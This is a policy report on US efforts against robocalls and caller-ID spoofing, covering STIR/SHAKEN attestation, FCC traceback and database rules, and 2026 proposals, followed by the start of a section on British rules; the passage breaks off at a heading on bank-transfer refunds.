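When a clinic phones a patient, the clinic's phone company, the originating provider, sends a set-up message with a signed token towards the patient's phone company. The token contains the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time, and a grade of A, B or C, called the attestation. The message also includes the location of the public key that matches the signature, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals that also describes the current system.

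Intermediate providers pass the token along. The patient's phone company, the terminating provider, fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the number on the way. The company then uses call-analysis software to combine the result with other evidence, such as the calling pattern, and decide whether to ring the phone, show a warning or block the call.

The attestation states how much the signing company knows.

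| Grade | What the signing company vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | The clinic got its number from the company that carries its calls |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the number | The clinic got its number from a different company |
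| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller | The call arrived from abroad |

A company may also give a C when it cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B. A grade of B or C means only that the signing company doesn't know enough to rule out a false number.

An email signature names the sender's own domain, but a call signature names the phone company. It proves that the company vouched for the number and that nobody changed the number afterwards, but not that the call is honest. A scammer who leases a phone number in the ordinary way can get a correct A-level attestation on every call. Consumer groups made this point in comments summarized by NCLC (2026), noting that callers can "rent" numbers temporarily. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States, because the callers have usually set up their own American phone companies.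 Once the victim answers, a second internet call connects the victim to a call center abroad.

### Who issues and revokes the credentials

The signatures are useful only if dishonest phone companies cannot easily get the certificates needed to make them. In 2018 the industry set up a Governance Authority under the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body, to write the policies. The company iconectiv applies those policies as Policy Administrator and gives each approved phone company a permit, officially a "Service Provider Code token". The phone company shows its permit to one of 11 approved Certification Authorities, which issues a digital certificate confirming the company's identity. Certificates expire, and a company that has lost its permit cannot get new ones.

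To get a permit, a phone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies describe what they do to stop illegal calls. The FCC complains that these requirements don't test whether the applicant is a legitimate business. More than 1,900 providers have joined, according to the Governance Authority (STI-GA, 2026).

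Few companies have been expelled for bad signing. The Governance Authority (STI-GA) told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked permits only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It also revoked some after the FCC had taken action against a company. When it pursued complaints about improper grades itself, the companies fixed the problem and kept their permits or got them back. The FCC knows of no Certification Authority that has been suspended or removed. STI-GA defends the industry-run design because it allows quick changes, and says it reacted quickly in 2025, but that reaction was a response to government action.

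### The timetable

The FCC opened an inquiry into caller ID authentication in 2017, and the main STIR protocol appeared in 2018. The TRACED Act of December 2019 required the FCC to mandate STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of phone networks by June 30, 2021. The FCC gave some companies more time, as it explains in *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). PolicyRisk's *FCC Asks Whether Caller-ID Authentication Deadlines Need Changing* (2025) lists the deadlines for gateway and intermediate providers.

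| Who has to sign | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Large originating providers | June 30, 2021 |
| Small providers that rely on other companies' connections to reach customers | June 30, 2022 |
| Other small providers (up to 100,000 lines) | June 30, 2023 |
| Gateway providers, for unsigned calls from abroad that show US numbers | June 30, 2023 |
| The first intermediate provider to receive an unsigned call | December 31, 2023 |
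| Anyone, on networks that do not use internet technology | None |

The FCC first gave all small providers until 2023, then set an earlier deadline for those without their own connections because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. Since September 18, 2025, an FCC (2025) rule has also required companies that hire a contractor to sign their calls to have them signed with the company's own certificate, so that the signature identifies the company responsible.

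The TRACED Act exempts older networks because they cannot carry the message that contains the token. Resellers that do not control the necessary equipment, small satellite phone companies, and companies that cannot get a permit are also exempt.

The length of the rule lag depends on which rule one counts. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 banned spoofing a number to defraud before scam robocalls reached their present scale, so that lag was close to zero. The duty to authenticate numbers took longer. Nobody has fixed a date when spoofing became common, but counting from the FCC's 2017 inquiry, the lag was about four years for large companies and more than six for intermediate providers. Congress accounts for little of the later delay, since the TRACED Act allowed only 18 months for the first deadline. Engineering work caused part of the earlier delay, and the lag continues for older networks.

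The end of the effect lag is also hard to identify. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls fell 27 percent in the first full year after the mandate, from 164,000 in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022, according to the FCC (2023). But they had already fallen 19 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 193,000 to 157,000, before any phone company had to sign a call. YouMail's estimates of unwanted calls show no lasting fall either, since they were back at about their 2019 level in 2025.

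These totals are only a rough measure of whether STIR/SHAKEN worked, because it targets false numbers rather than unwanted calls in general. If robocallers switched from false numbers to leased ones, the system would have achieved its narrow purpose without reducing the number of calls. A regular count of spoofed calls starting before 2021 would show whether spoofing fell, but the complaint and call totals don't separate spoofed calls from other calls.

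### How many calls arrive signed

Most of the data on signing come from two companies that sell services to phone companies. One of them, Transaction Network Services (TNS), analyzes calls for more than 150 providers. TNS (2024) reported that the seven largest carriers signed 85 percent of the traffic between them in 2023. That share was 86 percent in 2024 (TNS, 2025) and 85 percent in 2025 (TNS, 2026). Between smaller carriers, only 17.5 percent of traffic was signed in 2025. By mid-2026, the share was about 85 percent between the largest carriers and 20 percent between smaller ones, as TNS reported later that year.

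TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they reach its customers. That share fell from 49 percent in October 2024 to 38 percent in September 2025. It recovered to 48.8 percent in June 2026 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026*, 2026) and reached 54.8 percent in August, the highest so far (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

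Some of that recovery may come from a change in the sample. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) used data from "well over a hundred" phone companies, while the 2026 figures use data from "hundreds". Even at the record level, almost half of calls arrived unsigned, more than five years after the first deadline.

### What the grades reveal

A terminating provider needs to know whether the grade helps to separate good calls from bad. The August 2026 data from TransNexus allow a rough calculation. Out of every 10,000 calls that reached its customers, the numbers were approximately:

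| Grade | Calls | Robocalls among them | Robocall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |

(The three grades add up to 47.5 percent of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the gap between that and its total of 54.8 percent.)

A call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A, but the grades are a poor basis for blocking. A phone company that rejected every B and C call would stop 84 robocalls and 1,286 other calls, or about 15 other calls for each robocall. It would also let through the 54 robocalls with an A, or 39 percent of those with a grade. These figures overstate the benefit of blocking, because some robocalls are lawful.

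Providers with a high share of robocalls among their signed calls often give their calls an A, the highest grade. The FCC cites a finding that 89.4 percent of calls from the ten providers TransNexus considered the most prolific originators of robocalls had an A. The figure varies widely by month and was 97.4 percent in June 2026 and 71 percent in August. TransNexus ranks providers by the percentage of their signed calls that are robocalls, so a small provider can easily enter or leave the list, and the ten are not necessarily the biggest sources of robocalls. The percentages also describe all of these providers' calls, not just the robocalls.

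The FCC's proposals also cite figures on illegal calls. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported that 48 percent of them had an A. The American Bankers Association analyzed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Any A on those calls was wrong, because an A means the phone company has verified the caller's link to the number. A B might have been correct, since it doesn't cover that link.

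Calls from invalid phone numbers are an even clearer test, because no customer can have a right to a number that doesn't exist. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from such numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57 percent.

Nearly all these figures come from companies or trade groups that could benefit from FCC action. Numeracle and TNS sell ways to identify callers, and banks want phone companies to do more about criminals who impersonate them. The sources define bad calls differently, so their percentages can't be averaged, but all of them report that A-level attestation is common on calls that should not have it.

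The TRACED Act requires the FCC to report to Congress on the system every three years. In its 2022 report, the FCC found that the technology authenticates calls effectively when companies apply it correctly, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023). TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress* adds that the FCC thought some companies might be applying it inconsistently or incorrectly. Two trade groups for smaller carriers, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), point out that the report assessed whether the technology authenticated caller ID, not whether illegal calls declined. The FCC could therefore call the system effective while Americans still received billions of unwanted calls.

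The 2025 report focused more on how companies were using the system. According to the FCC's 2026 proposals, it found that signatures help investigators trace calls and help software label them. It also acknowledged improper grades and warned that trust can break down when dishonest phone companies take part. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) likewise describes uneven compliance after roughly five years of deployment.

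### Why signatures get lost

Most missing signatures are lost because many phone companies still exchange calls over older connections that cannot carry the token. If any handover on the route uses such a connection, the signature disappears, although a later company may add a new one with a C-level attestation.

If each handover has an 80 percent chance of using an internet connection, a call with one handover keeps its signature 80 percent of the time, but a call with three keeps it only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent). This is probably one reason the largest carriers do so much better, since they can hand calls directly to each other over internet connections. A small company also gains little from signing its calls if they then travel over somebody else's old equipment. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight filers who commented for the 2025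 report blamed non-internet connections for weakening the system, while five blamed improper A grades.

Some companies may lose signatures on purpose. A group of trade associations led by ACA International told the FCC that scammers deliberately route calls over old connections to make them harder to block, and TransNexus has raised the same suspicion. A company that did this could sign every call, as the rules require, without its name reaching the other end. But software that picks the cheapest route would lose signatures in the same way, so the loss alone does not prove intent.

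### Why companies give the wrong grade

The technical standard leaves each phone company to decide what counts as a customer's "legitimate" right to a number. Some accept a customer's general promise to use only numbers it is entitled to. Lingo Telecom did this in 2024, when it gave A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice.

Honest companies can also lack the information they need. A business may get its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another, which has no record of those numbers. Or it may buy its service through one or more resellers, in which case the company that signs the call knows its own reseller but not the caller.

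Financial incentives make the problem worse. Numeracle told the FCC that originating providers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A higher grade makes a call look more trustworthy to the next company, and the company that assigns it pays nothing if the grade is wrong. ZipDX, a phone company that analyzes robocall traffic, reported that some companies also assign grades that are too low to reduce scrutiny of their calls.

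The designers of SHAKEN expected reputation to correct this. Terminating providers would learn which companies signed bad calls and treat all their calls with suspicion. That can work only if signatures reach the terminating provider and the worst signers lose their permits, but many signatures are lost on the way, and the Governance Authority has rarely expelled anyone. Email worked out differently because Google could see the sender of nearly every message and reject the mail itself.

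### Proposals for older networks and caller names

In April 2025 the FCC (2025) proposed requiring phone companies to authenticate calls on older networks too. One approach would send the token separately over the internet, so that the terminating provider could collect it even though the call traveled over old equipment. ATIS, whose members write the standards for this, warned the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations" and asked for independent analysis before any mandate. INCOMPAS and CCA want the FCC to write rules on internet connections between phone companies, which would remove the old handovers. The FCC is considering both routes, and in May 2026 it described the authentication proposal as still pending.

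In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring terminating providers that tell customers a call has an A-level attestation to also show the caller's verified name. This would add information the signature lacks, because a number alone does not tell the recipient who is calling.

Consumer groups objected that the plan wrongly assumes calls with an A are unlikely to be spoofed, though one of them, NCLC, agrees that caller names might be useful one day. TNS made a similar objection and asked the FCC to fix the grades first. If a careless company gives a scammer an A and passes on whatever name he supplies, the display could make his call more convincing. The proposal was also still pending in May 2026.

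### The May 2026 proposals

On May 20, 2026, the FCC voted to seek comment on a larger set of changes, some of which respond to these objections. The changes would write the three grades into the FCC's own rules and specify how a company can verify a customer's right to a number. A company could give an A if it had assigned the number itself. If another company had assigned the number, a reseller could show a "delegate certificate" from that company. The FCC also asks whether ordinary businesses should be able to use these certificates. If so, a clinic that gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another could properly get an A. A general promise from the customer would no longer be enough, and invalid numbers could never get an A. The FCC would also ban companies from deliberately giving wrong grades and from selling better grades to customers who buy another product.

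Resellers would have to choose the grade for their own customers' calls, and the company that puts the call on the network would sign it with that grade. The FCC had earlier asked whether to end the resellers' exemption entirely. WISPA, a trade group for internet providers, replied that resellers could not comply because they lack the equipment. The new plan avoids this problem by leaving the signing to another company. But the FCC asks whether the plan might force that company to sign a call with an A grade it cannot check.

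Another proposal would require intermediate and terminating providers to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over an internet connection and show a North American number, with exceptions for emergency and other public safety calls. It resembles the bulk-sender rules at Google and Yahoo, which made authentication a condition of delivery. The rule would probably block some suspicious calls, since ZipDX's data show that the originating provider had not signed the call in about 35 percent of tracebacks (investigations that follow a suspicious call to its source). Gateway providers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad.

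Phone companies could get around this rule by using old connections, since the FCC would not require companies to block unsigned calls that arrive that way. The FCC therefore proposes to ban phone companies from deliberately choosing an old route when an internet route is available, and to make intermediate providers sign the unsigned calls they receive over old connections. It acknowledges that dishonest companies might respond by giving up internet connections entirely. If the old route is cheaper, it could also be hard to prove that a company chose it to lose the signature.

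The FCC wants to repeal the exemption for companies that say they cannot get a permit. Its staff found that 338 companies claimed it, in about 3 percent of the filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and that 272 of them gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption. Repeal would probably affect few calls. The FCC is less sure about ending the satellite exemption, which only nine companies claim. The Satellite Industry Association has asked it to drop or revise that idea.

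Permits would become harder to get and easier to lose. The Governance Authority would have to investigate applicants, use information from traceback investigators, and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter. The FCC suggests ten business days for acting on evidence of abuse. Phone companies would also have a stricter duty to vet the companies that send them calls.

Stricter grading can also hurt legitimate callers. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for deaf people's phone calls, says its phone company plans to give those calls a C. Convo fears that other companies will block them or label them as spam. The FCC asks whether such services should automatically get an A, and whether criminals would exploit that exception.

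The May proposals are not binding until the FCC votes on final rules. Comments were due 30 days, and replies 60 days, after the proposals appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

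## Duties on US phone companies

A signature identifies the phone company that vouched for a call, but it only helps if other companies refuse calls from those that vouch for scammers. For almost thirty years, American robocall law did not require them to. The TCPA imposed duties on callers, while phone companies had a much older obligation to connect the calls that reached them. McColo's internet suppliers could disconnect it within an hour because their contracts allowed it, but a phone company that refused another company's calls risked breaking federal rules, so the FCC first had to allow blocking.

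### From permission to duty

In 2017 the FCC let phone companies block calls that showed impossible numbers, such as ones no company had ever assigned. Two years later it let them use call-analysis software to block suspicious calls unless the customer objected. It then imposed duties, which it extended in stages to every company on a call's route. The dates below come from the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) and its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

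| Date | New duty |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Robocall Mitigation Database opens, and originating and terminating providers must file in it |
| May 2021 | Phone companies must answer traceback requests promptly |
| 2022 (order) | Gateway providers must file, with a plan for stopping illegal calls |
| 2023 (order) | All other intermediate providers must file |
| January 2024 | Phone companies must answer traceback requests within 24 hours |
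| September 2024 | Mobile companies must block texts that show numbers on a "Do Not Originate" list |

A Do Not Originate list contains invalid numbers, unused numbers, and numbers whose owners have asked to have them blocked. A bank might list a number that it uses only for incoming calls, since any text that appears to come from that number must be fake.

Gateway providers, the companies that bring foreign calls into the country, were an obvious target for regulation. Callers abroad are hard to sue, but gateway providers operate in the United States, and the FCC can cut them off from the phone network.

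Two broader rules cover the businesses a phone company deals with. The know-your-customer rule requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls. The know-your-upstream-provider rule applies to calls that arrive from another phone company, and requires "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the other company isn't sending "a high volume of illegal traffic". Neither rule specifies which steps are enough. The FCC deliberately left that to the companies, expecting them to find the best methods.

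### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The database is a public list on the FCC's website. Each phone company enters its business details, states how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN, and describes what it does to stop illegal calls. A company may accept calls directly only from companies on the list. If the FCC removes a company's filing, all other phone companies must stop taking its calls, so the FCC can put a company out of business without going to trial or having to collect a fine.

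Joshua Bercu, who directs the industry's traceback group, told Congress that the power to delist companies "gives real teeth to the regime" (Bercu, 2025). But registration takes very little effort, and dishonest companies can stay listed with few consequences, according to *Tired of Robocalls?*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). The FCC adopted a $100 filing fee, but the fee had not yet taken effect in early 2026, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*.

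False entries are a known problem. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that some filings used the stolen identities of real companies. The FCC is also looking into whether people create dummy filings in advance, so that a new company can send calls as soon as an old one loses its listing.

### One traceback, step by step

Suppose a woman receives a recorded voicemail that claims to come from her bank and flags it in YouMail's app. YouMail sends the recording and the call details to the Industry Traceback Group. The trade association USTelecom runs this group, which the FCC has chosen as the official investigator.

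Staff first check that the source is credible, that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that it is worth their time. They then enter the call in a secure online portal, which notifies the recipient's phone company. That company checks its records and enters the name of the company that passed it the call. The portal sends the same request to each earlier company in turn until it reaches the originating provider or a company fails to answer. The originating provider knows which customer made the call and can warn that customer or close the account. The group can also refer the case to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general.

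At first, investigators needed a separate subpoena for every company in the chain. Now each company has 24 hours to reply. A traceback took an average of 4.9 hops in 2024, so it should finish within about five days if everyone replies on time. The Industry Traceback Group doesn't publish how long tracebacks actually take, but its letter to the FCC (2025) includes the following figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
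|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected unlawful robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Phone companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| Of these, companies not seen before | 270 | 275 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and other legal demands received by the group | 198 | 330 |

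YouMail estimated that there were 25.7 billion unwanted calls in 2024, or about seven million for every robocall traceback. If the group picked calls at random, a caller who made 100,000 calls would have about a 1.4 percent chance of being traced. In practice, complaints draw attention to the largest campaigns, and one traced call can expose a caller who made millions. Tracing therefore raises q, the chance of being caught, mostly for big operations, while a small one can still expect to go unnoticed.

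The drop from 84 to 69 percent is a bad sign, although the group doesn't explain it. It may partly reflect new ways of dodging tracebacks. More companies now claim they can't find the traced call in their records. Others impersonate a reputable phone company, for instance by registering a similar web address, so that the real company appears to be the source. In about 7 percent of completed tracebacks, the originating provider said someone had hacked its customer's system to make the calls.

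The group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIMboxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls as if from ordinary cell phones. A caller abroad can control one over the internet, so the calls enter the US network as local mobile calls without passing through a gateway provider.

### How the FCC cuts a company off

Blocking a company for carrying illegal calls takes several steps. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau sends the company a notice that identifies suspicious calls. The company must investigate, then either stop the calls or explain why they are legal. If it doesn't, the Bureau issues an initial order that gives it a last chance to comply. A final order then requires the companies that take its calls directly to block them, starting 30 days later.

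The case of Veriwave Telco shows how slow this process can be. Recordings about a "National Tax Relief Program" increased in the three months before the 2024 tax filing season, which opened on January 29. The FCC notified Veriwave on April 4, got no answer, and issued its initial order on July 8. The filing season was over by then, and a final order would still have allowed another 30 days.

Removal from the database can work faster. On November 13, 2026, the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored several traceback requests and gave other companies two days to stop taking their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). The FCC doesn't need to prove that any particular call was illegal, because ignoring a traceback request is itself a violation.

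### Did the callers stop?

The auto-warranty case is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. For years, Americans got recorded calls warning that their car's warranty was about to expire. Many came from the Sumco Panama network, which made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021 and was later fined nearly $300 million by the FCC. In July 2022, the FCC ordered all American phone companies to stop carrying the network's calls. It later reported that auto-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99 percent, citing the call-blocking company Robokiller.

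Phone companies can evidently shut down a huge campaign when the FCC names the source and orders everyone to act. The calls nearly disappeared even though nobody collected the fine. However, the 99 percent figure comes from a company that sells call blocking and can observe only calls to its own users. It also covers only one sales pitch, so a caller who switched from car warranties to health insurance would count as a complete success.

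Total call volume suggests that other calls replaced much of the traffic. The network made five billion calls in a single quarter and accounted for a large share of the 50.5 billion robocalls YouMail estimated for 2021, but the yearly total has hardly changed since, and the dip in unwanted calls did not last. These figures can't show whether the same people made the later calls.

Student-loan calls are a clearer example of a script that came back. In December 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying calls from the provider Urth Access, which it considered a major source of recordings offering student-loan relief. In April 2024 it sent a notice about student-loan recordings to another company, DigitalIPvoice, which had served as the gateway provider for several of them. The calls had continued, but the FCC gave no call volumes, so it is unclear whether there were fewer of them.

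The largest test by number of companies began in December 2024, when the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct faulty database filings or explain why it should not remove them from the database. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, most of them in August 2025. YouMail counted about 2.1 billion unwanted calls in October 2025, compared with a monthly average of roughly 2.5 billion for the year.

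The timing is consistent with the removals having reduced unwanted calls, but the evidence is weak. Unwanted calls had averaged the same 2.1 billion a month in 2024, before any of these removals. The order also concerned faulty filings, and some of the companies removed may never have carried an illegal call or may already have been out of business. The removals probably made the database more accurate without cutting off many of the worst carriers.

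New companies also keep appearing. TransNexus reports that tracebacks in 2025 found 30 or more previously unseen providers a month, or at least 360 a year, up from 275 in 2024. Most were in the United States, according to their filings. ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, complained to the FCC of "sanctioned bad actors simply reappearing as new companies". The Traceback Group has found sets of providers that seem to be one business under several names.

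The reported origin of calls has also changed, with about half of tracebacks ending abroad in 2020 and fewer than 10 percent in 2025. TransNexus notes that providers report their own country, including in their database filings. The drop could therefore mean either that the gateway rules pushed foreign callers out or that foreign callers registered American companies, as the American Bankers Association believes many have.

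### Twenty-five carriers

The number of companies worth pursuing may be very small. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analyzed, and 45 for 90 percent. In April 2026, 10,872 companies had filings in the database, so 25 carriers is about one in 435 of them.

ZipDX used its own sample of calls, and another sample could produce a different list. The Traceback Group identified 714 companies in 2024, but that count includes honest wholesalers that unknowingly passed on a bad call, so it doesn't conflict with ZipDX's 25. A bigger uncertainty is whether the same 25 companies would be on the list a year later. If dishonest companies are as easy to replace as the monthly arrivals suggest, cutting off all 25 might help only until others take their place.

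Concentration results from how little short calls cost. Fifty years ago, a domestic long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale calls to American cell phones now cost less than a cent a minute and are often billed in six-second units. At one cent a minute, a million calls cost the caller $1,000 if everyone hangs up after six seconds. If each call were rounded up to a full minute, they would cost $10,000.

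That $1,000 is also about the most a carrier can earn from those million calls. Large wholesalers gain little from such traffic, and the Traceback Group says they discourage it because it ties up their networks. The FCC describes a cottage industry of small internet phone companies that specialize in it, often with few staff, rented servers and online sign-up. A few robocallers can make up most of a two-person firm's business.

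### Why SK Teleco stayed connected

A short list of offenders is useful only if someone acts on it. SK Teleco, a provider that originated scam robocalls, appeared in numerous tracebacks. Every traceback notifies the companies along the call's route, so those that took SK Teleco's calls received repeated notices. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that these companies kept carrying the calls anyway.

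The existing rule made this easy, because a wholesaler breaks it only by failing to take reasonable steps against a "high volume" of illegal calls, and the FCC has never said how many that is. The wholesaler can always point to the legal calls it also carries. It is sure to lose money if it cuts off a paying customer and unlikely to be punished if it doesn't. If a competitor would take over the traffic the next day, the public gets the calls anyway. This is a reason to issue one order that binds every phone company at once, as in the auto-warranty case.

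State attorneys general have also tried to pressure phone companies. In 2025 a joint task force sent warning letters to 37 small providers, then began investigating four of the country's largest intermediate providers. In late October 2026 the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their robocall protections or lose access to the network, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

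### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 the FCC began proposing to replace "reasonable steps" with specific ones. In an April proposal, it asked which identity details originating providers should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify, keep and recheck them. The FCC wants to be stricter about upstream providers than about customers, partly because there are far fewer providers. The US had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024 and roughly 11,000 phone companies.

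The upstream part of the May 2026 proposals would apply before a phone company signs or renews a contract with another one, and whenever it learns something worrying. It would have to do the following:

1. Collect information, including a real business address (not a P.O. box or virtual office), bank details, government identification for the owners and managers, and the names of everyone who owns 10 percent or more.
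2. Check the company's record, such as its database filing, its STIR/SHAKEN permit and any FCC enforcement against it.
3. Verify the answers by speaking to an owner or manager and looking for warning signs, such as stock photos of supposed staff or payment in cryptocurrency.
4. Monitor the calls that arrive for suspicious patterns.
5. Refuse or end service if there are objectively reasonable grounds to think that the company is sending illegal calls or is likely to.

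The proposal would also remove "high volume" from the rule, requiring companies to act against all illegal calls. The FCC suggests giving companies 30 days to finish a review after they receive negative information. ZipDX wants a 72-hour limit if the upstream company can't resolve the matter.

These steps would make it more expensive to replace a blocked company. Under present rules, a caller can replace one by filling in another form. Under the proposal, the caller would need a new address, a new bank account and a plausible manager to take a phone call, none visibly linked to the old company. Criminals can fake or hire each of these, but each one raises the fixed cost F and gives investigators a lead.

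A third proposal, from July 2026, would tighten the rules for the database. According to *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the FCC might screen filings before publishing them, ask for a letter of credit, and ban offenders from filing again. In egregious cases, it could remove a company before hearing its objections. The proposal would also widen the definition of a phone company to include some call centers and dialing platforms.

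The FCC also regulates the supply of phone numbers, because a caller with thousands of genuine numbers does not need to spoof. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) extended a certification requirement to all internet phone companies that get numbers directly instead of through another carrier. Previously, only new applicants had to certify that they complied with robocall rules. Companies that already had authorization must now file the same certifications within 30 days of the rules taking effect or lose that authorization.

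### Advice from the states, and objections from carriers

Forty-nine attorneys general have supported most of this and asked for more. In July 2026 they called for limits on "number cycling", in which a caller keeps switching numbers before call-analysis software can flag them (NAAG, 2026). In their September comments, they asked for stricter checks on upstream providers. Oregon's attorney general said some companies let scams through because "it's profitable to look the other way" (Nguyen, 2026).

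The attorneys general turned to the database in November. They want the FCC to check every filing before a company can send calls, demand evidence that the company is solvent, and keep the filings of removed companies public. They also want to require any company the FCC blocks to tell its customers. That requirement would help honest businesses, which may otherwise not learn that their phone company has lost access until their calls stop going through.

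Carriers object to the number limits because of their cost and their effect on competition. INCOMPAS (2026) told the FCC that restrictions on reselling and cycling numbers would disrupt wholesale arrangements that help smaller companies compete. It wants the FCC to finish the move to internet-based networks and strengthen call authentication instead, but these steps would do little about scammers who lease their numbers.

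Privacy is a more serious objection. Duarte (2026) reports in *FCC Robocall Proceeding* that a coalition of consumer-focused providers asked for "balanced, privacy-protective rules" in February, before the FCC published its vetting plans. Under the plan for upstream providers, thousands of companies would keep copies of each other's managers' identity documents for at least four years. Similar rules for customers could affect far more people, including victims of domestic violence and others with good reason to hide. The FCC says it does not want its rules to create new risks and asks what safeguards it should require.

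A phone company could also use the rules against a competitor. Many small providers can reach the public only through larger companies that sell to the same customers. Under the proposal, the larger company could end service after five business days' notice, which gives a small firm very little time before its callers can't reach anyone. The larger company would have legal protection as long as its decision was objectively reasonable. The FCC expects the two companies to settle any dispute themselves, but it also asks whether it should create an appeals process and penalize companies that abuse the power.

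Carriers' costs are hard to judge because the FCC has not estimated them for each requirement. It expects the expense to fall mainly on companies that have neglected this work, because it believes responsible companies already do most of it. That seems plausible for large wholesalers, which already vet their business partners. A small rural company with a handful of suppliers would have few checks to make but might have nobody trained to make them. The FCC proposes letting companies hire outside firms to do the vetting, but the companies would remain responsible for the result.

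### Where things stand

The FCC continues to enforce the existing duties while it considers the three proposals. In October 2026 it told phone companies to block Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls or correct its database filing (Keith (2026), in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). On November 19 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting American phone numbers directly. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, describes the vote as a measure against both scam calls and Chinese cyber espionage.

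The attorneys general filed their comments on the database proposal on November 9, and the FCC has yet to vote on final rules. The upstream rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and companies would have six more months to review their existing partners. If the FCC published the rules in January 2027, a wholesaler could wait until July 2028 to finish checking the companies it already serves.

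## Network and bank duties in Britain, Australia and Singapore

An American phone company that carries scam calls can lose its connections to other companies, but the victim usually bears the loss. Britain makes banks refund most people who are tricked into sending money by bank transfer. Singapore makes a bank or phone company pay only if it neglected a listed precaution. Australia fines phone companies that neglect their duties and has passed a law to extend such duties to banks and online platforms.

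### Foreign calls that show British numbers

A British phone call carries two numbers. Phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call started, and the recipient's screen shows the Presentation Number.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tightened its rules against spoofing in stages. In November 2022 it told phone companies to block foreign calls with a false British Network Number, but Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls* records that foreign calls showing British numbers remained a problem. From January 29, 2025, companies also had to block foreign calls that displayed a false British landline number, according to Ofcom's *New blocking requirements to protect consumers from scam calls from abroad* (2025). BT, the largest landline company, had started earlier and stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month.

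Mobile numbers were exempt because British travelers phone home from abroad. When a traveler calls over a foreign 4G or 5G network, the call passes through the traveler's own British phone company, which can check the number. A call from a 2G or 3G network may reach Britain through an international carrier that cannot check the number. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) concludes that at least some gangs very probably switched from landline to mobile numbers. Mobile companies told Ofcom that they received about six times as many foreign calls showing British mobile numbers as they knew to be genuine.

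BT objected that nobody had definitive evidence on mobile spoofing from abroad, and the carrier Tata Communications made a similar point. Ofcom accepts that it cannot measure the harm directly, and some of the unexplained calls come from internet phone services that lawfully use mobile numbers. Ofcom decided to act because the gap was so large.

From July 15, 2027, the first British company to handle such a call must withhold the number if nobody has verified it. The call will still go through, so travelers on old networks can reach home, but scammers can also get through. The benefit therefore depends on people ignoring withheld numbers. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24 percent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unknown British mobile number, 17 percent a withheld number, and 8 percent an unfamiliar foreign number. If people behave as they say, the rule will cut the share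 who answer by less than a third.

Ofcom dropped a stricter plan to route travelers' calls through their home networks wherever possible, because it would have raised customers' costs without adding protection. Its rules do not require phone companies to compensate victims.

### Who refunds a bank transfer

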